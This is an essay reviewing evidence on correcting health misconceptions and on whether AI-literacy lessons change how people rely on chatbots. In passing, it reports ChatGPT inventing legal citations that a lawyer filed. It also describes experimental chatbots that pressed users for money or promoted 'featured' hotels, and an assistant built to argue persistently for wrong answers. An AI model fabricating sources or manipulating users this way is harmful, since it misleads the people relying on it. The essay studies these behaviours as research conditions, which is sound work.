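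Tailored quit-smoking materials had a clear advantage over generic ones only when they came with extra mailings. Tailoring tends to add contact because the programme has to send out questionnaires, and a smoker who hears from a programme four times may think about quitting more often. But smokers weren't randomly assigned to trials with or without extra mailings, so the trials may have differed in other ways.

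The last row also doesn't prove that tailoring adds nothing. Reliably detecting a rise from 7 to 7.5 quitters in a hundred would take about 42,000 smokers in each group, and the ten trials behind that row had 11,024 altogether. An extra half a quitter per hundred would still be worthwhile if a website could do the tailoring at almost no cost. But in an earlier trial by Sutton and colleagues, tailored web advice did no better than standard advice.

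Krebs and colleagues found six extra quitters per 100 smokers and Cochrane found two, but the relative effects were similar. Tailored groups quit at 1.43 times the rate of comparison groups in the first review and 1.34 times in the second. The first review's quit rates, 20% and 14%, are based on smokers' own reports that they weren't smoking when asked, whereas Cochrane's reviewers used the strictest definition of quitting in each trial, and chemical tests where they existed. A looser definition counts more quitters in both groups, which widens the absolute gap between them.

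The newest synthesis, *Effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions among adults* (Hersi, Beck and colleagues, 2024), is no more encouraging about the quality of the trials. It reports 22 more quitters per 1,000 among people who received tailored or similarly personalized materials than among people who only answered the questions. But the reviewers rated the certainty of that figure as very low, and none of the trials confirmed quitting with a chemical test.

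Diet offers the strongest evidence for tailored over generic advice. Hodgins and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people given tailored advice ate 0.35 more servings of fruit and vegetables a day than those given generic advice, or about one more every three days. They also got 2.2 percentage points less of their energy from fat. But diet trials usually rely on what people say they ate, and people who have just read a personal report on their vegetable intake may remember eating more vegetables than they did.

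### Tailoring to what stops doctors

Researchers have also tailored programmes for doctors and nurses who don't follow clinical guidelines. They follow the three steps in *A checklist for identifying determinants of practice*: look for the obstacles, design a programme to match, then apply it and check the result. Interviews might show that nurses in one clinic have never read the guideline, while those in another have read it but have no time to follow it.

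Baker and colleagues (2015) reviewed 32 trials of this approach for Cochrane and could pool 15 of them. The odds that clinicians followed the recommended practice were 1.56 times as high with a tailored programme. If 50 in 100 clinicians would have followed it anyway, about 61 would with a tailored programme. The comparison groups were again mixed, with some getting an untailored programme and others none.

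According to SUPPORT Summaries (2016), health programmes identified obstacles through methods ranging from interviews and surveys to brainstorming by leading doctors. The programmes mostly responded with familiar measures, such as printed materials, workshops, and feedback on performance.

A programme can fail even when it is based on a detailed study of the problem. *Cluster randomised trial of a tailored intervention* tested a programme designed around the reasons English general practices weren't following the national obesity guideline. The programme did not improve care. The researchers had found many obstacles and had no reliable way to decide which mattered most. They suggested that future programmes should address time pressure, administrative constraints and financial disincentives, which training sessions can do little about.

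### From knowing to doing

Brainard, Wilsher and colleagues (2016), in *Methodological review*, examined 40 randomized trials of programmes built around health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. Some trials measured people's knowledge, some their behaviour and some their health.

All four trials that tested what patients knew about taking their medicine found an improvement. Two of eight trials succeeded in getting patients to take it as prescribed. Knowledge of diabetes improved in all four trials that measured it, but blood sugar improved in none of the three that measured it. By the final check, 23 of the 40 trials had improved at least one measure of knowledge, 13 had improved at least one of behaviour and three had improved at least one of health.

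The four trials that measured medication knowledge are separate from the eight that measured adherence, so the medication figures can't show whether patients learned the facts and then ignored them. They show only that it is easier for programmes to raise a knowledge score than to change behaviour.

Only 20% of the trials kept enough participants to the end to have a good chance of detecting a meaningful effect. If the three diabetes programmes did lower blood sugar, and each trial had a 30% chance of showing it, all three trials would still miss it about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Sixteen of the 40 trials also checked nobody after the programme ended. The usual blood test for diabetes reflects average sugar over two or three months, so it can understate a recent improvement.

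Depression was an exception. Knowledge improved in four of five trials, and stigma or willingness to seek help improved in five of six. Brainard and colleagues counted those attitudes as behaviour, but people who are willing to see a doctor don't always go.

A later review suggests the opposite. Walters, Leslie and colleagues (2020), in *Establishing the efficacy of interventions to improve health literacy and health behaviours*, found that behaviour improved in seven of the eight studies that measured it. They judged 18 of the 22 studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias, so weak methods may partly explain the seven improvements.

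The results may also be partly due to what the programmes did besides teaching. Seven of the eight brought people together in person, for between two and a half and 36 hours. In one, community health workers taught Korean American women about cancer screening in a small group, then phoned them every month for six months and helped them navigate the health system. If more of those women got screened, the phone calls and practical help may be much of the reason.

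### Is knowledge the wrong target?

*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) draws on meta-analyses from health, the environment and other fields to rank intervention targets from least to most effective at changing behaviour. It ranks targets within the person separately from those in the person's surroundings.

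| Rank | Within the person | In the person's surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | Knowledge | Legal and administrative sanctions |
| 2 | General skills | Trust in institutions |
| 3 | General attitudes | Beliefs about what others approve of |
| 4 | Beliefs | Monitoring and reminders |
| 5 | Emotions | Beliefs about what others do |
| 6 | Skills for the specific behaviour | Material incentives |
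| 7 | Attitudes to the specific behaviour | Social support |
| 8 (strongest) | Habits | Access |

Access here means making the behaviour easier, for instance by offering vaccines at work. Albarracín and colleagues conclude that policymakers should help people get round obstacles, and that knowledge and beliefs are prominent but ineffective targets. Correcting a misconception falls somewhere between the first and fourth rows on the left.

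The ranking is weakened by comparing programmes that different researchers tried on different people for different behaviours. A campaign that teaches the public about vaccines reaches many people who already know the facts and many who don't want a vaccine. A clinic at work can quickly raise vaccination among people who want a vaccine but haven't got round to having it. Access programmes may look more effective partly because they work on people who are already close to acting.

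The main response to the ranking is that knowledge can be necessary but not sufficient. Suppose patients take a medicine correctly when they understand the instructions, can afford the medicine and have a daily routine for it, and not otherwise. Of 100 patients, 60 understand the instructions, 50 can afford the medicine and 50 have a routine. If these three factors are unrelated, 15 patients take it correctly (100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5).

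Teaching everyone the instructions raises that number from 15 to 25. Making the medicine free, without teaching, raises it to 30, so a ranking would put access above knowledge. Doing both raises it to 50, a gain of 35 patients. The two separate gains add up to only 25, because some patients lacked both the knowledge and the money and needed both kinds of help. A trial of teaching alone would undervalue teaching for the same reason.

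The numbers are invented, but researchers can test the argument's prediction that teaching will do more for people who face no other obstacle. The argument is also a reason to look for cases where a single error is the only obstacle, as when a patient misreads a pill label or turns down a vaccine because of a myth.

Education alone sometimes changes behaviour. Young, Waddell and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of food safety education*, found two large randomized trials in which courses improved how children and young people handled food. The typical effect was 0.20 standard deviations, which would put the average trained child ahead of about 58% of untrained ones. For adults, the two small randomized trials in the pooled analysis measured only intentions.

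### Finding the gaps first

HIV prevention researchers in the 1990s faced the problem that many people knew how the virus spread but still didn't use condoms. The psychologists Jeffrey Fisher and William Fisher proposed in 1992 that prevention needs information, motivation and behavioural skills. Motivation includes a person's own attitudes and what they think their friends expect. Skills include buying condoms and raising the subject with a partner.

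The method starts with elicitation, in which researchers ask a small sample of the group open questions to find out what its members already know, want and can do. They then design a programme around the gaps and test whether behaviour changes. This is targeting rather than tailoring, because everyone in the group gets the same programme, based on the sample's answers.

Elicitation revealed errors that a quiz on the virus would have missed. University students could explain how HIV spreads and still rely on the rule of thumb that a partner they knew well was safe, which another lesson on transmission would not have addressed. Fisher, Fisher and colleagues (1996) tested a programme for students that addressed such rules directly and used group discussion and role play to build motivation and skills. A month later, participants reported using condoms more than students who hadn't taken part,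 and some preventive behaviour was still more common among them at a later follow-up.

That result supports the programme as a whole but doesn't show how much the first step contributed. To find out, researchers would have to compare it with a programme of the same length, with the same discussions and role play, that was written without asking students anything. Most of the advantage of tailored smoking materials disappeared in this kind of comparison.

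For chatbots, elicitation could begin by asking a few dozen lawyers how they would find out whether a case that ChatGPT cited was real. Some might say it must be real because the chatbot found it somewhere, which is a misconception. Others might know it could be invented but not know where to look it up, or know where but not think it worth the time. Schwartz already knew where to look up a citation, so a lesson on how to check would have taught him little. A programme for lawyers like him would have to correct the belief that ChatGPT was a search engine, and then give them a reason to act when a search for a case finds nothing.

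## What happened when medicine corrected one specific misunderstanding?

When researchers corrected one specific misunderstanding about pill labels, flu vaccines, medical research or antibiotics, people usually understood the subject better, at least briefly. There is much less evidence that they behaved differently, and none of the studies below showed better health. Some of the people who held these misunderstandings wanted to do the right thing but had the wrong facts, while others had separate reasons for not doing it.

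### Reading a label and counting the pills

Terry Davis, Michael Wolf and their colleagues showed 395 patients the labelled bottles of five common medicines and asked how they would take each one. The patients came from three American clinics that mainly serve poor people. MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading* reports that 47% misunderstood at least one label. Many thought a child should take a tablespoon of an antibiotic instead of a teaspoon.

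One label had the instruction "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", which 84% of patients stated correctly. When the researchers asked patients to count out the pills for one day, 80% of those with adequate literacy correctly counted out four, compared with 63% of those who read at a seventh- or eighth-grade level and 35% of those who read at or below a sixth-grade level.

The most common mistake was taking two pills a day, according to Northwestern University's *Study Finds Many Patients Don’t Understand Their Prescription Medicine Labels* (2006). Wolf blames awkward wording there, not arithmetic, but Davis and colleagues thought weak number skills might also have contributed. Either way, doctors who check understanding by asking patients to repeat an instruction will miss this mistake.

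Wolf responded by rewriting the label. The Universal Medication Schedule replaces "take 1 tablet twice daily" with "take 1 tablet in the morning and 1 tablet at bedtime". It allows only four times of day (morning, noon, evening and bedtime), uses numerals, and gives each dose its own line.

In tests with imaginary prescriptions, people understood the new wording better. *A Patient-Centered Prescription Drug Label to Promote Appropriate Medication Use and Adherence* (Wolf, Davis and colleagues, 2016) then tested it with 845 real patients who had diabetes or high blood pressure. A pharmacy serving eight health centres in Virginia randomly assigned each patient to receive either the new labels or standard ones for the whole study. The new labels also had larger type and a small chart of the doses.

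Researchers asked patients how many pills they took at a time, at what hours, and how many a day. After nine months, 85.9% of patients with the new labels described their whole regimen correctly, compared with 77.4% of those with standard labels, a difference of about one patient in twelve.

The trial also measured whether patients took their medicine as prescribed. Based on pill counts at nine months, 33.8% of patients with the new labels did, compared with 28.0% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Only about 450 patients were still taking part by then. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,000 in each group, so the trial can't rule out a useful effect.

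A label can fix only part of the problem, though. At nine months, about 81% of all patients could describe the right way to take their medicines, and about 31% were adherent by pill count. If both measurements covered the same patients, at least half of them knew what to do and didn't do it. Wolf and colleagues had expected cost and side effects to reduce adherence.

The new labels had little room to help most patients. Three quarters of the medicines were taken once a day, and more than 90% of the prescriptions were refills, so patients already had a routine. Among patients with limited literacy, the odds of adherence, measured by pill count, were about five times as high with the new labels. But the 95% interval ran from 1.15 to 22.37, and the researchers tested many subgroups, which makes a chance finding more likely. Understanding improved clearly among English speakers but not among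 Spanish speakers, possibly because the translated times of day didn't suit everyone.

A study of more than 1,150 patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, found much larger gains. After eight pharmacies changed their labels, the share of patients taking contraceptives as prescribed rose from 65% to 93%, according to the University of Georgia's *Patient-friendly prescription labels improve medication adherence*. For asthma medicines, it rose from just over a third to 65%. These are before-and-after figures, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. The study also covered antidepressants, but the university's announcement gives no result for them. Wolf and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of redesigned labels at the retail chain Target, which found no benefit to adherence or health.

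A rewritten label can help patients only if pharmacies adopt it. In *Efficiency, Efficacy, and Power in the Implementation of a Medication Adherence Aid* (2018), Cherian, Sarkar and colleagues interviewed pharmacists at a public health system that had limited success with the new schedule. The pharmacy lacked suitable software, and pharmacists felt a tension between using the new labels and working quickly. They also had less power than other professionals to change how prescriptions were written.

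*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of official rules and templates for drug information. Better structure and user testing generally helped people find and understand information, but no study directly showed fewer medication errors, hospital stays or deaths.

In one of those studies, 120 people taking statins, which lower cholesterol, estimated how likely a side effect was. Those who saw the word "common" guessed 34.2% on average, while those who saw the equivalent number guessed 8.1%. Using the number prevents that overestimate without anyone having to find out who would make it.

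Good average scores can hide an important failure. Yang and colleagues describe a test of a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, with 710 consumers. Of these, 98.2% understood that they should give the first dose, but only 81.1% understood the whole sequence of checking the person, giving the drug and calling emergency services.

### The belief that a flu shot causes flu

The standard flu injection contains no live virus, so it can't cause flu. It can cause a short fever, which is easy to mistake for flu. In *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?*, Nyhan and Reifler (2015) tested whether correcting the belief that the vaccine can cause flu would make Americans more willing to get vaccinated. In the nationally representative 2012 survey they used, 43% of respondents held this belief.

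The researchers randomly assigned respondents to receive different information, and some received a correction of the myth. The correction reduced the false belief. But it also reduced the intention to get vaccinated among the people most worried about side effects, according to Dartmouth's *Study* (2014). Nyhan's explanation, in Medical Xpress (2014), is that the correction led these people to "bring those other concerns to mind". The experiment measured intentions, not whether people later got the vaccine.

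Surveys had given good reason to expect a better result. In *Influenza vaccination motivators among healthcare personnel*, a study of 468 staff at an Israeli hospital, 48.7% agreed that the vaccine can cause flu, including 22% of doctors and 61% of nurses. Those who agreed had 72% lower odds of being vaccinated. *Using the health belief model to identify barriers to seasonal influenza vaccination* found in 2019 that Australians who held the belief were also less likely to be vaccinated.

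But people who dislike vaccines for other reasons may agree with any criticism of them, and will still dislike them after one criticism is refuted. In a German study of people at high risk from flu, *Why are older adults and individuals with underlying chronic diseases in Germany not vaccinated against flu?*, 53.8% thought vaccination could cause an infection, whether or not they had been vaccinated.

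*Identifying reasons for non-acceptance of influenza vaccine in healthcare workers* examined forms on which staff explained why they had declined the vaccine. The forms gave little sign that staff believed the well-known myth that the vaccine causes flu. Many reasoned that they were unlikely to catch flu because they had never had it, and correcting the myth would not address that belief.

### Do corrections backfire?

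A correction can backfire in two ways. In Nyhan and Reifler's flu vaccine experiment, the correction made the false belief less common but weakened some people's intention to get vaccinated. In other studies, the correction seemed to strengthen the false belief itself, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to teach people facts.

*Misinformation lingers in memory*, a 2017 experiment with 120 people in four groups, reported that a correction designed to frighten people about disease strengthened their belief that vaccines have side effects. The group that saw it scored 0.67 points higher on that belief than the control group at first, and 2.17 points higher at a later test. Ecker and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the result in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*. None of their corrections increased misconceptions at either time, compared with a control group or with people's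 own earlier answers.

The flu result also looks weak. Kathryn Haglin repeated that experiment in 2017 and did not reproduce the backfire, according to *Why the 'Backfire Effect' on Flu Vaccines Might Not Hold*. The original effect appeared only among the participants most worried about side effects, and subgroup results are more likely to be due to chance.

A correction may achieve little even if it doesn't backfire. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* retested a passage explaining that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine doesn't cause autism. Reading the passage had no detectable effect on belief in the autism link, but it slightly reduced the belief that the vaccine has serious side effects, from 2.38 to 2.15 on the study's scale.

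A Dutch trial in older people had more success. *A media intervention applying debunking versus non-debunking content to combat vaccine misinformation* randomly assigned them to a video that addressed myths or one that didn't. The odds of rejecting the autism myth were 2.44 times as high after the debunking video, and the odds of rejecting the claim that flu vaccination weakens the immune system were 1.27 times as high. If half of viewers rejected each claim after the other video, about 71% and 56% would reject them after the debunking video. The trial measured answers to survey statements, not vaccinations.

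The replications are a reason not to withhold corrections for fear of making things worse, but they give much less reason to expect corrections to change what people do.

### Patients who mistake research for treatment

A clinical trial may assign drugs at random and bar doctors from adjusting the dose. Some patients still assume they will get whatever treatment suits them best. Researchers call this the therapeutic misconception, and it is a problem because patients can't properly consent to something they misunderstand. A person who mistakes a companion chatbot for a therapist similarly misunderstands whose needs the relationship is designed to serve.

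Paul Appelbaum and colleagues first described the misconception in 1982, after interviewing psychiatric patients. Some could explain placebos and random assignment in general. But when asked how the trial would choose their own treatment, one patient said, "I hope it isn't by chance", according to *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*. Like the patients with the pill bottles, this patient could repeat the facts without applying them.

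Measuring the misconception took decades, partly because researchers didn't agree on what it was. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, argued that without a consistent definition nobody could properly measure how common it was or test a remedy. A later ten-item scale, validated with 220 trial participants, runs from 10 to 50, with higher scores meaning more misconception. It covers three errors: expecting treatment to fit one's own needs, not realizing that a trial's main purpose is to advance knowledge, and expecting too much personal benefit because one misunderstands the methods.

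In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) used this scale to test a way to correct the misconception. They asked 154 patients with heart disease, cancer, diabetes, high blood pressure or depression to consider joining a made-up trial for their own condition. All the patients saw a standard explanation of the trial, but a randomly chosen 74 first watched a 12-minute slideshow about why trials exist and how they differ from care. The slideshow explained that researchers don't know which treatment is better, can't choose who gets which, and limit doses to keep the results valid. The patients did not know that the study itself was a randomized trial.

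The group that saw the slideshow scored lower on the scale, but the paper is inconsistent about how much lower. Its main results give average scores of 24.9 with the slideshow and 30.9 without it, a difference of 6 points. Its abstract gives 26.4 instead of 24.9, a difference of 4.5 points. Only the first difference reaches the 5 points that the researchers had decided beforehand would be a meaningful change. The slideshow group also had more college graduates, who tended to score lower, but a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for education.

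Some researchers had feared that patients who understood trials better would refuse to join. In the slideshow group, 38 of 74 were willing to join, compared with 45 of 80 in the other group. That difference is not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out the effect they feared. The slideshow could have lowered willingness by as much as 20 percentage points or raised it by about 10.

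Patients who were willing to join scored 27.9 on the scale and those who weren't scored 27.8, so the misconception doesn't seem to have driven the decision. That doesn't make the correction a failure, because its purpose was to let patients make an informed choice, and a patient who understands the trial and still joins has made one. However, the researchers asked their questions immediately after the explanation, so it isn't clear whether patients would have remembered it during a real trial.

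### Antibiotics in two villages

Many people think antibiotic resistance means the patient's body has become resistant, as in the French survey described earlier. The first objective of the World Health Organization's global plan against drug resistance is to improve public awareness. *The Consequences of AMR Education and Awareness Raising* (Haenssgen, Xayavong and colleagues, 2018) examines a small awareness activity in two villages in southern Laos.

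About 30 people in each village spent half a day on games, a role play and discussion. In one game, players passed a "germ" around a circle until the music stopped, and the germ evolved whenever someone gave a wrong answer to a question about medicines. The organizers also taught a few rules, such as using antibiotics only when a certified health professional prescribes them.

The researchers tried to interview every adult in both villages before and after the activity, and matched the two sets of answers for 1,130 people. Of these, 58 had taken part, 208 had talked about the activity with others, and 864 had no contact with it. They compared how the groups' answers changed over three months, to subtract changes that would have happened without the activity. But this wasn't a randomized trial. The researchers had picked well-known villagers for the activity, and those who took part were better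 educated than average.

The share of participants who recognized the technical Lao term for drug resistance rose from 27.6% to 91.4%. It also rose from 36.2% to 58.8% among people with no contact with the activity, possibly because the first interview had introduced them to the term. Participants gained about 41 percentage points more than people with no contact.

Participants could know the term without understanding it. The share who explained it in terms of antibiotics or germs rose only from 1.7% (one person) to 3.5% (two people). Many more now explained it with a familiar Lao expression for the body getting used to medicine. The activity seems to have given them a new word for an idea they already had, one close to the original misconception.

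The message hardly spread. More than 90% of participants talked to other villagers about the day, but only 17% of the people who heard about it indirectly remembered anything about antibiotics. Those who remembered were richer and better educated than those who didn't.

The effect on behaviour is unclear. Participants reported only 18 illnesses in the first survey and 12 in the second. People who had taken part in the activity or heard about it seemed to get more antibiotics from clinics and other formal providers afterwards. But among participants the rate rose only to the level where the other groups had started, so the increase could be chance. The organizers had not set out to change behaviour.

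An increase in antibiotic use is still a plausible side effect. Someone who learns to get antibiotics only from professionals may go to a clinic more often and come home with more antibiotics. *Antibiotic knowledge, attitudes and practices*, a broader survey by the same project, found that people in that part of Laos who were reluctant to buy antibiotics over the counter had disproportionately high antibiotic use.

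Haenssgen and colleagues report that a similar activity in northern Thailand led to rumours and more use of informal healthcare. They also cite a Danish leaflet advising pig farm workers not to have sex as an example of how warnings about resistance can stigmatize people.

Other people's actions may matter more than information. *New impulses from international development for more comprehensive and balanced public engagement* reports that villagers' behaviour was closer to official advice when someone else helped them through an illness, for instance by driving them to hospital.

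### Changing the label or changing the mind

| Misunderstanding | What changed | Understanding | Behaviour or intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "twice daily" | The label | Better after nine months | No clear overall gain in adherence |
| The flu shot causes flu | Information about the vaccine | Fewer people believed the myth | Lower intention among the most worried, not reproduced later |
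| A research trial is personal treatment | A 12-minute explanation | Better immediately afterwards | No clear change in willingness to join |
| What drug resistance is | A half-day activity | More people knew the term, few the meaning | Unclear |

The new label improved understanding no more than the best explanation did. On a common scale, the label's nine-month gain was about 0.3 standard deviations, while the slideshow's immediate effect was 0.4 to 0.5. The label's advantage is that patients see it every time they open the bottle, so they don't have to remember a lesson. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly. A fair test would randomly assign patients to a new label, a short lesson, both or neither, and count their pills for a year.

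Changing an object also works only if people are looking at it when they make the mistake. A better pill label can help someone who is about to take too few pills, but new packaging for a flu vaccine won't reach someone who never goes to the clinic.

People's motives seem to matter at least as much. Most patients who misread a label want to take their medicine correctly, so they have no reason to resist better instructions. Someone who declines a flu shot may have several reasons, and correcting one leaves the others. In Laos, the villagers also depended on what clinics gave them, and knowing more couldn't change that. These differences fit the argument that teaching helps most when people face no other obstacle.

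While Schwartz was writing his brief, he had no reason to prefer invented cases to real ones, much as a patient who counts out two pills instead of four has no reason to prefer the wrong dose. Once the other side questioned the cases, admitting the mistake would have been embarrassing and possibly expensive, so a correction would probably have worked better before he filed the brief than after.

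## Does teaching people how AI works change how they use it?

Lessons about how AI works usually increase what people know, or think they know, about it, but their effect on how people use it is less consistent. Some lessons made people more careful when caution was warranted, while one mostly made them reject good advice. None of the experiments that measured use or intended use tested people more than two days after the lesson.

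Teaching people about AI is also harder than rewriting a pill label. A patient who learns what "twice daily" means knows how many pills to take, but a person who learns that a chatbot predicts words still has to work out which of its answers are wrong.

### Four minutes of reading

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short text on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen pupils, chosen at random, read how ChatGPT predicts the next token, where it goes wrong and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of hallucinations. The other 17 read only the introduction, which described what ChatGPT is and what it does well. The full text took a little over four minutes to read on average. Every pupil then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of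 the recommendations were wrong.

Pupils who read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected 37% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. They felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, though not about its limitations.

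Rejecting wrong advice didn't help the pupils much, because they then had to solve the puzzle themselves, which they did in 22 of 69 cases. At that success rate, reading the full text lowered a pupil's score by about 0.6 right answers over the eight puzzles. The design exaggerates this loss, because the researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the options once a pupil rejected it. Pupils who rejected a correct answer could therefore no longer choose it.

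With so few pupils, the true effect on how often they accepted wrong recommendations could be anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier trials with better results. In Chiang and Yin's trial, people who read a short warning that an AI system did worse on unfamiliar data accepted less of its wrong advice. In Morrill and Noetel's, a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Earlier experiments generally used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Chiang and Yin's text also told readers when to expect errors, which is more useful than knowing that errors happen.

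### Machine, tool or companion?

How a lesson describes AI can affect people's beliefs about its mind without affecting how much they rely on it. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos, each under five minutes, with the same introduction, conclusion and account of how language models learn from data. The middle section explained how the models produce text in one video, covered the tasks they suit in another, and presented them as possible social companions with intentions of their own in the third. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of the videos or none.

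Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired. The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The gap remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video. On emotional capacities, the companion group averaged 2.15 and the others 1.62.

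People who watched the machine or tool video did not give lower ratings than people who saw no video. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, since most people's were already near the bottom of the scale. The experiment shows that a message can strengthen the impression that AI has a mind, but it provides no evidence that explaining how AI works weakens that impression.

A second study, in August 2025, measured reliance on AI. 604 adults watched either the same videos or no video, then answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, including both right and wrong ones. One self-contradictory answer said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that diving there was banned.

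The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities, but it didn't make people rely on Theta more. Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen. The machine video's only effect was that people agreed less often with the self-contradicting answers, 57% of the time compared with 62% across all groups.

Half of the self-contradicting answers were right, so rejecting more of them should not improve scores on average. Outside the experiment, a contradiction is probably a better sign of error, and someone who notices one has at least read the answer closely.

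### Suspicion or discernment?

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), an overview of research on trust, argues that AI literacy recalibrates trust rather than simply raising it. It cites a study in which digital literacy was associated with more trust in medical AI, and AI literacy with less. But the Estonian pupils lost trust mostly in the recommendations that deserved it.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a workshop in a French school. In it, 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 spent two hours learning how language models produce text and why a fluent reply can be wrong. They also practised in small groups, where they were given a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary. Another 40 pupils had no workshop.

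Two days after the workshop, the pupils who had attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot, and the other 40 did the same exercise. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils did not know that half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Those who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the faulty prompts, compared with 67% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, compared with 10.3.

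A lesson that only made people suspicious would lower their acceptance of good and bad outputs alike. Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(share of good items accepted) − z(share of bad items accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who accepts good and bad items equally often has a d′ of 0, however trusting or suspicious they are. The table shows d′ calculated from the average acceptance rates in the two school experiments. The items were ChatGPT's recommendations in Estonia and the suggested prompts in France.

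| Pupils | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, introduction only | 81% | 56% | 0.73 |
| Estonia, full text | 63% | 49% | 0.37 |
| France, no workshop | 79% | 67% | 0.38 |
| France, workshop | 74% | 52% | 0.62 |

The Estonian text seems to have made pupils worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones, and the French workshop seems to have made them better, but neither change is well established. Clerc and colleagues calculated d′, a measure of this ability, for each pupil separately. It averaged 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .15). They suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they had noticed, by rewriting the prompt or asking again.

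The French study also has weaknesses that the smaller Estonian one lacks. The school's timetable, not chance, decided which classes attended the workshop. The researchers left out 27 pupils who attended but missed the test, and the comparison group got no substitute lesson. The researchers also did not account for pupils in the same class sharing teachers and habits. The workshop lasted about 30 times as long as the Estonian reading, so practice may not be the reason it worked better.

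### Choosing what to ask

People can also be discerning about which questions they ask a chatbot. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tried to teach this for health questions. They analysed answers from 592 Australian adults without a university education who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. They randomly assigned each participant to see an animation lasting 3 minutes 40 seconds, a set of seven images with the same messages, or an unrelated infographic on healthy eating.

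Participants then rated whether they would ask ChatGPT about seven situations, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). For questions that usually need a clinician, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for gout, the averages were 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 after the infographic. Trust in ChatGPT fell in both groups that saw the lesson, but all three groups were about equally willing to ask safer, general questions, such as what gout is, with averages of about 3.9.

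Of the lessons tested on adults, this one had the most selective effect, perhaps because its images gave specific examples of questions to try and questions to avoid. Those examples also made the test easier, since participants only had to apply a distinction they had learned minutes earlier. The study measured participants' intentions but did not check what they later asked ChatGPT or whether they could spot a wrong answer to a safe question.

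The distinction may also become outdated. Ayre and colleagues based their messages on what ChatGPT could do in early 2024, and they note that it has since gained the ability to draw on real sources.

### Playing the part of the model

In the most elaborate lesson, people acted as a language model in training. For *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), Fan, Ge and colleagues built a game of about 15 minutes in which players first choose likely next words, then imitate example answers, and finally pick the better of two acceptable replies. A wrong choice raises the player's "loss", the error score that training is meant to reduce. The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to play the game or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

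Players rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards (55.2 points compared with 51.4) on a ten-item version of MAILS, the scale described earlier. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, possibly because both lessons discussed AI's limitations.

Everyone then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, one asked for money by any means without giving a cause, and one recommended hotels and promoted certain "featured" ones. Across the three, players had 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot. In the group that watched the video, 32% paid the chatbot that gave no cause. If the same reduction in odds applied to that chatbot, the figure would drop to about 22%.

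The evidence for an effect is thin (p = .045), and the experiment was done in a single sitting with imaginary money. The result also looks more like general resistance than discernment, because players gave in less often to both the charity and the apparent fraud. Fan and colleagues found some signs of selectivity, in that players who did pay offered more to the charity and less to the other chatbot than people who had watched the video. But these comparisons include only people the chatbots persuaded, and the game affected who was persuaded.

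Knowing more about AI does not seem to explain the resistance, since neither self-rated literacy nor trust predicted whether a participant gave in. The game also included examples of manipulative messages and an exercise in writing persuasive ones, so it may have worked by teaching people to recognize persuasion. Testing a version without that material would show whether learning how models are trained helps.

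### Finding out the right answer

People can also learn when to distrust a chatbot without a lesson, if someone tells them when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others.

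When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

But an assistant that is always wrong is easy to identify. With a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten, feedback would mostly confirm that it is usually right, and a user would need many examples to learn which kinds of question it gets wrong. Outside an experiment, people often don't find out the right answer.

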